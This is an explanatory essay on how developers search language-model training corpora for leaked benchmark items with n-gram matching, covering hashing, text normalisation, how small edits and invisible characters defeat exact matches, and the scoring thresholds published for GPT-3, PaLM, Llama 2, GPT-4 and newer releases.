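# What n-gram matching misses when searching training data for leaked test items

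## How test items are looked for in training data

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers that developers use to compare language models. GSM8K, for instance, consists of school arithmetic word problems, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. A training corpus is the text a model learns from before it is tested. Corpora are very large. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes four models that learned from the same 22 trillion tokens. A token is a word or piece of a word that a model processes as one unit.

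Developers want a benchmark score to measure how well a model handles unfamiliar questions. The score no longer measures this when the training data contains the test items or text that reveals them, a problem researchers call contamination. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) describes contamination as an unintended overlap between training and test data, and lists OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper among the first to draw attention to it. OpenAI looked for runs of words that appeared in both the training data and the test items, and most developers still do.

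### How the items get in, and what they do to a score

The K2-Horizon team lists three ways test items get into training data: web pages quote benchmark questions, developers generate synthetic text from benchmark problems, and public training datasets sometimes include the part of a benchmark reserved for testing. The team found all three kinds of source when it cleaned its own data. About two thirds of the documents it removed came from a synthetic dataset about data science, a public instruction dataset and two web datasets.

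*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, found complete validation and test splits in existing training collections. Often the benchmark's fields had been inserted into a template, so the question and answer were exact copies with stock phrases between them. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination from a model's internal activity, also counts less direct leaks: paraphrases, the source document behind a question, and online discussion of the benchmark. It notes that each raises scores by a different mechanism and to a different degree.

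If a model saw a test item during training, it may solve the item or recall the answer, and we can't tell which from its score. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched web text for benchmark questions and found that a large majority of the leaked ones appeared next to their correct answers.

It is harder to tell how much a given leak affects a model's score. The Olmo 3 team trained two matched models on 100 billion tokens each, one on data with the matches removed and one on the original data. Removing the matches substantially lowered scores on the reading tests DROP and SQuAD and on the mathematics test Minerva. But on GSM8K, which had leaked completely, the model trained on the cleaned data did better. The developers of Marin, another open model, had seen the same effect and attributed it to the leaked copies being formatted differently from the test questions. The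 lower scores on the other tests are ambiguous too, because the team also removed the benchmarks' training splits, including more than 60,000 DROP examples. The cleaned data therefore lacked some legitimate practice material as well as any answers the model could have memorised.

### N-grams

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. Take an invented test item of 31 words:

> A baker packs 12 rolls in each box. On Monday she fills 9 boxes and sells 7 of them. How many rolls are left in the boxes she did not sell?

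Without capitals and punctuation, the item's first 13-word n-gram is "a baker packs 12 rolls in each box on monday she fills 9". The second starts one word later, at "baker", and ends with "boxes". The last runs from "them" to "sell". A text of L words has L − n + 1 n-grams, so this 31-word item has 31 − 13 + 1 = 19 n-grams of 13 words and 31 − 8 + 1 = 24 n-grams of 8 words.

An exact match is an n-gram that appears in both the test item and the training data. A web page that copies the whole baker problem shares all 19 of its 13-word windows. A page that copies only the last sentence, which is 12 words long, shares none of them, but it does share five 8-word windows. Shorter windows therefore catch more copied fragments, but they also match ordinary language. Many pages could contain "how many rolls are left" and be unrelated to this problem.

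How much text an n-gram covers depends on whether n counts words, tokens or characters and, for tokens, on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic-centred model, uses 8-token n-grams. The model's tokenizer produces 1.86 tokens per Arabic word, so eight tokens cover a little over four words. With a common general-purpose tokenizer, which produces 4.17 tokens per word, they would cover fewer than two. Xu and colleagues compare strings of 50 characters instead.

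### The index and the stream

The usual search builds a small index from the benchmark and passes the large corpus by it. The team behind *MixtureVitae* (2025), an open corpus of about 211 billion tokens, documents the steps in unusual detail:

1. Normalise the test items, which means rewriting them in a standard form so that trivial differences do not count. The team unifies variant Unicode characters, converts everything to lower case, splits the text into tokens and drops common English words such as "the".
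2. Cut the result into n-grams, here of 13 tokens. The team discards exam instructions and other boilerplate, as well as any n-gram that also occurs in the benchmark's own training split.
3. Hash each n-gram. A hash function computes a number of fixed length from a piece of text, always the same number for the same text. The index is a table of these numbers.
4. Stream the corpus. A program reads one document at a time, puts it through the same normalisation, cutting and hashing, and looks up each resulting number in the table.
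5. Record the hits: which documents matched, and which benchmarks they matched.

The first step affects which passages match. Removing only the common words "a", "and", "are", "in", "of", "on" and "the" would shorten the baker problem from 31 words to 23 and reduce the number of 13-word windows from 19 to 11. Each window would also span more of the original text. The same processing must apply to the test items and the training data, or true copies will fail to match. Jais 3's developers, for example, merge variant spellings of Arabic letters in both the benchmark index and the scanned text.

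Hashing makes the search practical. Suppose a developer wants to check 10,000 items, each as long as the baker item, against a corpus of a trillion words. The items yield 190,000 windows of 13 words. Comparing every window with every position in the corpus would take about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ comparisons. With a hash table, the program makes one lookup per position, or 10¹² in all, and a lookup takes roughly the same time however many entries the table has. At eight bytes each, the hashes fill about 1.5 megabytes. The corpus doesn't have to fit in memory, because the program can discard each document after checking it. Two different n-grams can have the same hash, but 64-bit hashes have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, so a trillion lookups against 190,000 entries would give 0.01 accidental hits on average.

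The Allen Institute's search tool, decon, which the K2-Horizon and Jais 3 teams also use, takes two further shortcuts. Because nearly all lookups find nothing, it first checks a compact table that quickly rules out non-matches. It also tests only one n-gram every few tokens, and examines the text on both sides only after a hit. Skipping n-grams makes the search slightly less sensitive. With 8-token n-grams tested every 3 tokens, as in Jais 3, a shared run must be at least 10 tokens long to guarantee a hit.

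The search is fast. The package page for decon on PyPI, the public repository of Python software, describes an example run on 30 gigabytes of web text in 5.16 million documents. Building the index took 39 seconds and the scan took 176 seconds, or 34 microseconds per document. At that rate, one machine would scan the 21.6 terabytes of training data released with K2-Horizon in about 35 hours. Each document can be scanned independently, so developers can also divide the work. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA builds the benchmark index once, shares it between all runs and processes the training data in pieces on separate machines.

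Xu and colleagues index the corpus instead of the benchmarks. Their index takes up 44 percent as much space as the text itself, and building it for 46 terabytes took the equivalent of 50 days on a single large machine, whereas decon built its benchmark index in 39 seconds. Once the corpus index exists, anyone can look up a new test item within seconds, even if the item's benchmark is newer than the index. With a benchmark index, each new benchmark requires another pass over the whole corpus.

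### Two uses of a match

*A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways developers use n-gram matches. They can remove matching text from the corpus before training, or leave the corpus unchanged and set aside the matching test items when they score the model.

Decontamination in the strict sense means removing matched text before training. The K2-Horizon team deletes the whole document that contains a match. NVIDIA's *Downstream Task Decontamination*, a guide to its data-preparation software, describes a procedure that removes less. It cuts out the matched n-gram with some text on either side, splits the document there and keeps the pieces that are long enough. It is worth checking whether a given corpus has been decontaminated. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which presents a corpus machine-translated into 36 languages, removed matching documents from the English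 sources for its own training comparison, but the released corpus has not been decontaminated.

Researchers can flag test items after training without having to retrain the model. The MixtureVitae team dropped every problem with at least one matching 13-gram and scored its model again. The score went from 0.53 to 0.54 on GSM8K, stayed at 0.38 on the programming test MBPP, and rose from 0.19 to 0.23 on the instruction-following test IFEval. The team concludes that leaked items do not explain the model's strong results in mathematics and coding.

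*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), a study of how the wording of training text relates to benchmark accuracy, combines two checks for contamination. The researchers re-scored their models without the flagged test items. They also removed every row of a 630-million-row corpus that shared a 13-word n-gram with the benchmarks, 0.13 percent of the total, and trained new models on selections from the rest. These checks rule out only the contamination that a 13-word search can find, although the researchers take them to rule out contamination "at both ends". A leaked item that the search missed would remain in both the training data and the supposedly clean test items, and neither check would reveal it. An unchanged score after re-scoring can mean either that the leak did not help the model or that the search flagged the wrong items.

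The two uses also produce different counts. Removal gives the share of documents that match, while flagging gives the share of test items that match, and neither can be calculated from the other. In MixtureVitae, nearly 342,000 documents, or 0.1 percent of the corpus, matched HumanEval, a programming benchmark of only 164 problems. The team attributes these matches largely to common code snippets. Most developers do not publish their corpora, as *Excess Separability* notes, so outsiders can seldom produce either count.

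### Misses and false alarms

A false negative is a leaked item that the search misses. A false positive is a clean item that it flags. Two ratios describe how often each happens:

- recall = leaked items flagged ÷ all leaked items
- precision = leaked items flagged ÷ all items flagged

Suppose 100 items of a 1,000-item benchmark have leaked, and a search flags 80 items, of which 60 are among the leaked ones. Recall is 60 percent and precision is 75 percent. The developer reports a contamination rate of 8 percent where the true rate is 10. In general,

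reported rate = true rate × recall ÷ precision,

so misses push the reported rate down and false alarms push it up. The two can cancel. A search with 50 percent recall and 50 percent precision would report exactly the right rate while half of the items it flagged were clean and half of the leaked ones went unnoticed.

Both errors occur in the audit of *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a small model that screens prompts for attacks. Its developers first compared runs of four characters, which removed 92 to 96 percent of the candidate training rows. Almost any two texts in the same language share strings that short, so the developers switched to runs of three words. In the later check, 27.1 percent of a Russian set of attack prompts overlapped with the training data, compared with 0.07 percent for an English translation of the same material.

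Precision is easier to estimate than recall, because someone can read a sample of the flagged documents and judge them. Estimating recall requires knowing about the leaks that the search missed, which are among millions of documents that nobody reads. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing both before choosing 13-token n-grams. The Olmo 3 team tuned decon by repeatedly reading its output, but decon's first version still failed on SQuAD because of a preprocessing fault, and it handled DROP wrongly because that benchmark pairs short questions with long passages.

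The K2-Horizon team states that its search will not find paraphrased or translated items. Of the 197,149 matches it removed, about 172,000 were near-exact copies. Most leaked items may be near-exact copies, or those may just be the ones an n-gram search can find. If the second explanation is right, the open questions are which leaked items the search misses and how much the published counts would change if someone found them.

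## How small edits, formatting and inserted characters break an exact match

A search for exact 13-word matches treats a 13-word stretch that differs from the test item by one word the same as a stretch that differs in every word. In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) object that n-gram definitions of contamination "only target direct duplications" and so miss simple paraphrases. Smaller edits also break matches, such as changing a word, numbering the sentences or inserting an invisible character.

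### Changed, added and missing words

The baker problem has 19 windows of 13 words and 24 windows of 8. Suppose a web page has "sold" where the test item has "sells", its 16th word. The 13-word windows that start at words 4 to 16 all contain "sells", so 13 windows break and 6 survive. Of the 8-word windows, the 8 that start at words 9 to 16 break and 16 survive. A substitution breaks at most n windows, and fewer near the ends of the item. Changing the last word, "sell", breaks only one.

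Adding a word breaks slightly fewer windows than substituting one. If the page has "and then sells", all the original words are still there in order, and a window breaks only if it spans the gap between "and" and "sells". With 13-word windows, 12 break and 7 survive. With 8-word windows, 7 break and 17 survive. In general, inserting a word breaks up to n − 1 windows, deleting or substituting one breaks up to n, and swapping two neighbouring words breaks up to n + 1.

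A few edits are enough to remove every match. Every block of n consecutive words must contain a changed word. An item of L words contains ⌊L/n⌋ non-overlapping blocks (L divided by n, rounded down), so it needs at least that many substitutions, and changing words n, 2n, 3n and so on is enough. The baker item needs two substitutions at n = 13. Replacing "fills" with "packs" and "left" with "still" gives a problem that reads naturally, has the same answer and shares no 13-word window with the original. At n = 8 it needs three, which must fall on words 8, 16 and 24. Replacing "box" with "carton", "sells" with "sold" and "left" with "still" is enough.

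An editor can produce the same result unintentionally. Changing boxes to trays throughout the item replaces words 8, 14 and 27. The longest unchanged run is then 12 words, so no 13-word window still matches, and only 5 of the 24 windows of 8 words do. Numbering the sentences can also break matches, even if every word stays the same. The item's three sentences have 8, 11 and 12 words, so inserting a "2" and a "3" between them breaks every 13-word window. Ten of the 8-word windows lie inside a single sentence and still match.

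### Edits at random

If each word changes with probability p, independently of the others, a window survives only when all n of its words stay the same. The chance of that is (1 − p)ⁿ. Olsen, Lison and colleagues (2026), in *FindMyText*, a tool that looks for near-verbatim passages in large corpora, use the same factor to estimate how many word n-grams two near copies should share. Applied to the baker item, it gives these figures:

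| Words changed | n | Chance that a given window survives | Average number of surviving windows | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 | 0.51 | 9.8 of 19 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 8 | 0.66 | 15.9 of 24 | above 0.99 |
| 20% | 13 | 0.05 | 1.0 of 19 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 8 | 0.17 | 4.0 of 24 | 0.74 |

The averages are misleading at the higher rate because the surviving windows come in clusters. A run of 16 unchanged words contains four 13-word windows, while a run of 12 contains none. About one 13-word window survives per copy on average, but three quarters of the copies have none, so a search that needs only one match per item would miss them. At n = 8, it would miss about one in four.

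Real edits are not independent. Someone who rewrites the first sentence and copies the rest leaves a long run intact, so more windows survive than the formula predicts. A search and replace instead spreads its changes through the whole text, as in the tray example.

It is hard to say how often leaked items contain edits like these, because finding them takes a more tolerant search. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which presents a search engine for approximate matches, reports 36 samples (1.4 percent) that an exact search had missed. However, an approximate match may not be a leaked copy. One question in MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, begins "The sum of two numbers is 25 and their difference is 11". The corpus contained "The sum of two numbers is 139 while their difference is 19". An exact search at n = 8 would not match the two, because the longest run they share is six words, but they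 are different problems with different answers.

### Short items

An edit breaks a larger share of the n-gram windows in a short item than in a long one. For items of various lengths, the table gives the number of windows, how many still match after one substitution in the middle, and how many well-placed substitutions are needed to leave no matches.

| Words in item | 13-word windows | Left after one edit | Edits that remove all | 8-word windows | Left after one edit | Edits that remove all |
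|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | – | – | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 25 | 13 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| 31 | 19 | 6 | 2 | 24 | 16 | 3 |
| 60 | 48 | 35 | 4 | 53 | 45 | 7 |
| 120 | 108 | 95 | 9 | 113 | 105 | 15 |

When an item is shorter than 2n words, at least one word belongs to every n-word window. *SoftMatcha 2* quotes a 15-word MMLU question about the difference between direct and alternating current. The question has three 13-word windows, and all three contain words 3 to 13. Changing any of those 11 words removes every match.

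An item shorter than n words contains no n-word windows, so the search labels it clean even if the training data contains a perfect copy. With 13-word windows, this applies to every quiz question of 12 words or fewer.

Developers have several ways to handle short test items. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, note that GPT-3's developers varied n between 8 and 13 depending on the benchmark. The *MultiSynt/MT* index includes n-grams of every size from 8 to 13. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a search for 50-character strings that uses the entire item when it is shorter. A six-word question is still too short for an 8-gram, and searching for a whole short question will turn up matches in many unrelated places.

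Another option is to make the item longer. For multiple-choice benchmarks, Singh and colleagues append the correct answer to the question before they look for matches. This adds windows, but they span the end of the question and the start of the answer, so they don't match a page that lists all four options before giving the answer or prints the answers at the bottom.

A short match is weaker evidence of a leak, so developers have a reason to require a stronger match for short items, as the tool described in *Olmo 3* does. Under such a rule, a short leaked item has to meet a higher standard even though one edit breaks a larger share of its n-grams than it would in a longer item.

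### Same words, different characters

A copy with the same words in the same order can still fail to match, because programs compare character codes and text that looks the same can have different codes.

Czuma (2026), in *Invisible to humans, visible to machines*, compared 4,000 biomedical abstracts from the PubMed Central archive with the versions that four public databases supply to programs. In the archive, 52.9 percent of the abstracts contained typographic punctuation, such as curly quotation marks and long dashes, and 27.2 percent contained special spaces. PubMed kept any typographic punctuation in only 12 of 2,113 abstracts and otherwise substituted plain keyboard characters. OpenAlex kept special spaces in none of 1,085 abstracts. Semantic Scholar kept the thin space in 93.8 percent of cases but the no-break space, which prevents a line break, in only 8.4 percent. A dose range of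 "300–500 mg" has an en dash in one database and a hyphen in another, so a literal search for the first form misses the second.

Benchmark questions are not biomedical abstracts, but they too reach training corpora by several routes. Olsen and colleagues list what can happen to a page along the way: text extraction, removal of menus and other boilerplate, division into segments, normalisation and reformatting. They note that such changes can defeat even standard methods for finding near-duplicates. These are common differences, with words from the baker item where it has a suitable one:

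| Difference | Test item | Training text | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | On Monday | ON MONDAY | lower case |
| Punctuation | in each box. | in each box; | punctuation removal |
| No-break space | 12 rolls | looks identical | Unicode normalisation |
| Joined letters from a PDF | fills | ﬁlls | Unicode normalisation |
| Word split at a line end | boxes | box- / es | a rule that rejoins words |
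| HTML | 9 boxes | `<b>9</b>&nbsp;boxes` | removing tags and decoding entities |
| Markdown | 9 boxes | `**9** boxes` | removing emphasis marks |
| LaTeX | 12 × 9 | `12 \times 9` | converting to one notation |
| Digit separator | 1000 | 1,000 | deleting the comma |
| Zero-width space inside a word | sells | looks identical | a rule for invisible characters |
| Cyrillic "а" for Latin "a" | packs | looks identical | a table of look-alike letters |

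Many of these differences occur together in a single corpus. *LightOnOCR* (2026) describes training data for optical character recognition (OCR), which turns images of pages into text. Its developers combined PDFs, scans, scientific papers and transcriptions from several models. Some transcriptions had LaTeX or fragments of HTML where the developers expected Markdown, and others had stray code markers or watermark text. The developers had to convert everything to one format before training.

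The order of the cleaning steps matters. If a program deletes punctuation before it removes HTML tags, `<b>9</b>` becomes "b9b" because the tag's letters stay in the text. Markup can also share symbols with mathematics. *Evaluating Cloud and Self-Hosted OCR Systems for Arabic, English, and French Documents* (2026) removed the double asterisks that mark bold type in Markdown before comparing a system's output with the correct text, but kept single asterisks because expressions like `3*4` need them. Markdown also uses single asterisks for italics, so under this rule an italic word keeps its asterisks and doesn't match the plain one.

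Mathematical notation is harder to standardise. Deleting the backslash turns `12 \times 9` into "12 times 9", whereas "12 × 9" either keeps its sign or becomes "12 9". The fraction one half may appear as "1/2", as the single character "½" or as `\frac{1}{2}`. Removing punctuation turns the first into "12" and the last into "frac12". A program has to parse the notation to recognise that all three forms represent the same number.

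### One inserted character

The effect of a stray character depends on the unit that n counts. If a zero-width space gets into the middle of "sells", the word looks normal, but a program treats it as a different word, or as two words if it splits text at that character. Either way, 13 of the 19 windows of 13 words break, as they do for "sold".

When the search matches character strings, an inserted character breaks only the strings that span it. Xu and colleagues start a new 50-character string at every word. The baker item has 139 characters, including spaces and punctuation, which is enough for 21 such strings. The zero-width space breaks 11 of them and leaves 10 intact. Fifty characters cover about 11 words of this item, so the damage is similar to that for an 11-word window.

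The effect on tokens is less predictable. A tokenizer often stores a common word and the space before it as one token. If an invisible character interrupts a word such as "sells", the tokenizer splits the word into fragments, perhaps "sel" and "ls", with one or more tokens between them for the character. One token becomes three or more, and every window that contained the original token fails to match.

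Token n-grams can also fail to match where word n-grams still do. A program that splits text into words at any white space treats a line break, an ordinary space and a no-break space alike, but many tokenizers do not. Czuma points out that replacing a no-break space with an ordinary one changes the bytes and therefore the token sequence. "How" at the start of a line and "How" after a space may be different tokens, as may "box" and "Box". Developers who use token n-grams therefore benefit from normalising the text before they tokenise it.

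### What normalisation repairs and what it damages

Each normalisation step removes some differences that matter along with those that don't. Both texts go through the same steps, so a word damaged by normalisation still matches its own copy, but words or numbers that were different may now look the same.

Converting text to lower case lets headings and the first words of sentences match, but it doesn't fix any other difference in the table above. It also merges "US" with "us" and "May" with "may", which rarely matters in a 13-word window because the other 12 words must match too. It loses more information in code and formulas, where N and n can be different variables.

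Developers can remove punctuation by deleting it or by replacing each mark with a space, and each method causes different errors. Deleting it turns "1,000" into "1000", as desired, but also turns 3.5 into 35. *A Survey on Information Retrieval, Text Categorization, and Web Crawling* (2012) gives an older example from search engines. Deleting full stops usefully turns "U.S.A" into "USA", but a user who searches for a company called C.A.T. gets pages about cats. *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (2026) replaced each mark with a space when scoring corrected scans. This turns 3.5 into "3 5", which stays distinct from 35, but "1,000" becomes "1 000" and no longer matches "1000". Splitting the number into two words also shifts every later word in the window.

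Both methods drop minus signs and operators. "x + y" and "x - y" become the same two letters, so two programming tasks that differ only in an operator look identical. Results also depend on which characters the program counts as punctuation. A rule that covers only the marks on an English keyboard turns "300-500" into "300500" and leaves "300–500" unchanged, so the two forms differ more than before.

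Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, defines several normal forms. One of them, NFKC, replaces characters with plainer equivalents. It turns no-break and thin spaces into ordinary ones, separates joined letters such as "ﬁ", and converts full-width digits and the slanted letters of mathematical type into normal ones. It leaves curly quotation marks and dashes alone. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), which measures how much of a book a model reproduces, therefore follows NFKC with a separate table of punctuation replacements, and deliberately keeps the rest of its normalisation minimal. NFKC also keeps zero-width spaces, soft hyphens (invisible marks that show where a word may break) and Cyrillic look-alikes, so an item with one of these still fails to match, even though many people would expect NFKC to fix it.

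Most of the damage NFKC does is to numbers. It turns 10² into 102 and 1½ into "11⁄2". Removing HTML tags does the same to powers, turning `10<sup>2</sup>` into 102. This case is more common. In Czuma's sample, 18.4 percent of abstracts set superscripts or subscripts with tags, and only 0.2 percent used the special Unicode digits. The LaTeX form `10^2` also becomes 102 if the program deletes punctuation. All three versions then match each other, as the developer wants, but they also match the number one hundred and two.

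Accents require a similar choice. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for French PDF-to-Markdown Conversion* (2026) makes removing accents optional, because OCR systems often get them wrong. The ICDAR organisers kept "é" and "e" distinct. Removing accents lets a search find badly scanned copies, but it also makes French words such as "ou" (or) and "où" (where) identical.

White space can be removed entirely, or each run of spaces and line breaks can be collapsed to one space. Collapsing is almost harmless and repairs most differences in layout, but not words that a PDF has split across two lines. To rejoin those, the ICDAR organisers removed the soft hyphen and the line break after it. An ordinary hyphen at a line end is ambiguous, because the same rule would repair "box-es" but turn "well-known" into "wellknown".

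Removing all white space keeps spacing differences from breaking a match, but it also removes the boundaries between words and numbers. "1 12" and "11 2" both become "112", and word n-grams are no longer possible. For GPT-4, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI removed all spaces and symbols from the test items and the training data, picked three random 50-character strings from each item and flagged the item if any of them occurred in the training data. Line breaks, punctuation and emphasis marks can't break such a match.

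Changing one word can easily break an exact match. Without spaces and symbols, the baker item has 106 characters and 57 possible 50-character strings. If a copy has "sold" instead of "sells", the 53 characters before the change and the 49 after it are intact, so only the first 4 strings still match. A search that picks three strings at random would flag this copy about one time in five. A 13-word search that checks every window would always find it, because 6 windows still match. According to the report, small differences between the two texts can cause false negatives.

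### Stop words and the MixtureVitae pipeline

The *MixtureVitae* pipeline normalises Unicode with NFKC, converts text to lower case and drops common words, usually called stop words. A web page might contain the baker problem with "ON MONDAY" in capitals, joined letters in "fills" and a no-break space after "12". Lower case repairs the first difference, and NFKC repairs the other two. The protocol has no separate step for punctuation, so whether "box." matches "box" depends on how the tokenizer treats the full stop. The protocol doesn't mention HTML tags, LaTeX or invisible characters, but its boilerplate filter also covers formatting artefacts.

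Removing stop words restores matches broken by small changes of wording. If a page has "left in boxes" where the item has "left in the boxes", the missing "the" would break 6 of the 19 windows. Without stop words, the two versions are identical.

Removing stop words also makes an exact match easier to break. The baker item has 23 words left after "the" and six other common words are removed. "Sells" is the 12th, and all 11 windows contain it, so a copy that changes it to "sold" has no match. If the program had kept the stop words, 6 windows would have survived. The minimum number of word changes needed to break every window falls from ⌊31/13⌋ = 2 to ⌊23/13⌋ = 1. Each window also spans more of the original text, which makes an accidental match less likely but increases the chance that an edit breaks a real one.

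The effect of an insertion depends on the list of stop words. If "then" is on the list, changing "and sells" to "and then sells" leaves all 11 windows matching. If it isn't, the insertion falls between words 11 and 12 and breaks all 11. A longer list might also contain "she", "them", "how", "each", "did" and "not", which would cut the item to 16 words and 4 windows. It would also make a question about the boxes she did sell identical to one about the boxes she did not, although the answers are 84 rolls and 24.

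With this pipeline, the MixtureVitae team flagged 84 of GSM8K's 1,319 problems, 169 of MBPP's 500 and 112 of IFEval's 541. Each flagged item shares at least one run of 13 consecutive tokens with the corpus after stop words are removed. An item the same length as the baker problem, with one word changed near the middle, would not be flagged, so the team could still have counted such items in its re-scoring.

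### A case where normalisation did not help

Normalisation does not always improve the search. Singh and colleagues compared four ways of scoring contamination on 13 benchmarks and seven models, judging each by how much the items it flagged seemed to raise a model's score. Two of the methods convert the text to lower case and remove punctuation, and two compare it unchanged. For the Pythia models on TriviaQA, a benchmark of quiz questions, the two methods without normalisation did better.

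The methods differ in more than normalisation, but comparing two of them, Token-Match and Token-Extend, comes close to isolating its effect. Both count the tokens of an item that lie in matching runs of at least eight tokens. Token-Extend can also tolerate mismatches, so its original developers saw no need to normalise the text. In this comparison it tolerated none, so it marked the same tokens that Token-Match would mark on unnormalised text.

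Singh and colleagues hypothesise only that normalisation may hurt detection for this benchmark and this training corpus. They saw the pattern nowhere else, and all four methods gave roughly the same result on TriviaQA for the Llama 1 models, which were trained on a different corpus. One possible explanation is that normalisation adds false matches. Without capitals and punctuation, a short question full of names and common phrases may share more eight-token runs with unrelated pages, and the extra items would dilute the group that had really leaked. Singh and colleagues did not test this explanation, and without a list of the leaked items, they could not tell whether normalisation had added false positives or hidden real matches.

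## From matches to a verdict: scores, thresholds and false positives

After a search returns a list of matches, a developer still has to decide how much of a test item must match before the item counts as leaked. Published rules differ, so the same edited copy can count as a leak under one rule but not another.

### The published rules

The simplest rule comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. OpenAI flagged a test item if any of its n-grams appeared anywhere in the training corpus. For each benchmark, it set n to the length in words that 95 percent of the items reach, with a minimum of 8 and a maximum of 13. The exception was very short puzzles such as anagrams, for which n was 2. OpenAI called the rule conservative because it wanted to be confident that the remaining items were clean. The rule flagged anything doubtful, so it favours recall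 over precision.

Google's developers used a stricter rule for PaLM, a language model from 2022. They gave each item a contamination score, the share of its n-grams that appear in the corpus. For an item of L words,

n-gram score = matching n-grams ÷ (L − n + 1).

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second family of language models, describes an earlier method that used n = 8 and flagged items with a score of at least 0.7.

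Meta's own rule counts tokens. A token is contaminated if it lies in a run of more than ten tokens that the item shares with the training data:

token score = tokens in matching runs ÷ all tokens in the item.

Meta called items with a score below 20 percent "clean" and items with a score of 80 percent or more "dirty". It also allowed up to four mismatched tokens in each matched run.

For GPT-4, OpenAI flagged an item if any of the three random 50-character strings described above matched, rather than computing a score. Whether an edited copy is flagged therefore depends partly on which strings the program picks.

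Singh and colleagues proposed a score that ignores everything except the longest matching run:

longest match = tokens in the longest matching run ÷ all tokens in the item.

The table applies the five rules to two copies of the baker item. It counts words instead of tokens and allows no mismatches.

| Rule | Copy with "sold" for "sells" | Copy with "and then sells" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: any shared 13-gram | 6 of 19, flagged | 7 of 19, flagged |
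| PaLM: 70% of 8-grams | 16 of 24 (67%), not flagged | 17 of 24 (71%), flagged |
| GPT-4: three random strings | 4 of 57 strings match, flagged 20% of the time | 8 of 57 strings match, flagged 37% of the time |
| Llama 2: token score | 30 of 31 (97%), dirty | 31 of 31 (100%), dirty |
| Longest match | 15 of 31 (48%) | 16 of 31 (52%) |

PaLM's rule separates the two copies only because its threshold happens to fall between the two results. Under this rule, changing one word near the middle is enough to keep any item of fewer than 34 words from being flagged. The same edit hardly affects the token score, since both halves of the item still lie in long matching runs. It cuts the longest match roughly in half, which is the most a single substitution can do. Whether the remaining match is long enough to flag the item depends on the threshold.

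The scores also differ in how they treat scattered fragments. Suppose the baker problem is nowhere in the corpus, but one page contains "a baker packs 12 rolls in each box" and an unrelated page contains "how many rolls are left in the boxes". With n = 8, GPT-3's rule flags the item. The token score is 16 of 31, or 52 percent, while the longest match is 26 percent and the n-gram score is 8 percent. Meta's developers repeated their analysis with minimum run lengths of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens because a model is unlikely to have seen a whole item if its pieces are scattered across the corpus.

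### Rules in newer releases

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, compiled the procedures that nine model releases disclose. Every method the releases name compares wording. None of the methods the researchers reproduced removed, on its own, more than 6.5 percent of the reworded or equivalent tasks they had found. The n-gram lengths range from 10 for DeepSeek-R1 to 20 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which also used exact and substring matching. Two Qwen releases from Alibaba used 13. Google reported using n-grams and some form of semantic comparison for Gemini 2.5 but gave no details of either. The researchers add that newer releases either don't mention decontamination or refer back to older releases.

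These lengths matter a lot for the edited baker item, whose longest unbroken match is 15 words. A 10-word search finds 12 of its 22 windows, a 13-word search finds 6 of 19, and a 20-word search finds none. The verdict also depends on how many matches a developer requires. A developer who requires one matching 13-gram and a developer who requires most of them to match would both appear in such a list as users of 13-grams.

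Second-hand summaries of the rules also conflict. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) describes Llama 3's method as similar to Llama 2's, with 8-token n-grams, but Spiesberger and colleagues list only exact matching. They list 13-grams for GPT-3. OpenAI used that length to remove text before training, but used lengths from 8 to 13 in its later analysis of test items. For Olmo 3, Spiesberger and colleagues give 13 as the length of the first search, and later steps examine only its hits. The K2-Horizon team, which uses the same tool, gives the tool's default length as 5, so the Olmo team may have changed the setting.

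The *K2-Horizon* team raised the n-gram length for questions from 5 tokens to 8. They split each test item into a question, an answer and, if there is one, a passage, and a document gets a lower score if it has the question without the other parts. When the program finds a matching 8-gram, it extends the match token by token and computes a score in which rare n-grams count more than common ones. In the baker item, a run that includes "packs 12 rolls" would count more than "how many rolls are left". Short items must match more closely than long ones. The team removed documents that scored 0.85 or higher.

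That threshold helps explain why most of the matches the team removed were near-exact copies. Looser copies that scored below 0.85 stayed in the training data and weren't counted. The team also scanned for 208 benchmarks but removed matches for only the 18 on which it reports results. Anyone who tests the models on another of those benchmarks can't assume that its items were removed.

### How clean items get flagged

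Many benchmarks take a passage from a public website and ask questions about it. If the corpus includes the website, the item matches even if its question and answer are absent. OpenAI's rule flagged more than 90 percent of the items in three reading benchmarks, QuAC, SQuAD 2 and DROP. In every match the team inspected by hand, it found the source passage but not the questions with their answers. The test gives the model the passage anyway, so having read it before is at most a small advantage. In a German–English translation benchmark, the rule flagged a quarter of the items. The matches were mostly fragments of news in one of the two languages, and none of the flagged items appeared alongside its translation in the corpus.

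A match on the question alone is also weak evidence that a model had an advantage. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) separates items whose question alone appeared online from those whose question and answer appeared together. On one benchmark, Llama 2 70B Chat answered 63 percent of the clean items correctly and 64 percent of those leaked with the answer, but only 50 percent of those with a question-only match. OpenAI's search for GPT-4 checked only questions and similar input text, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* acknowledges that leaving out the answers may have increased false positives.

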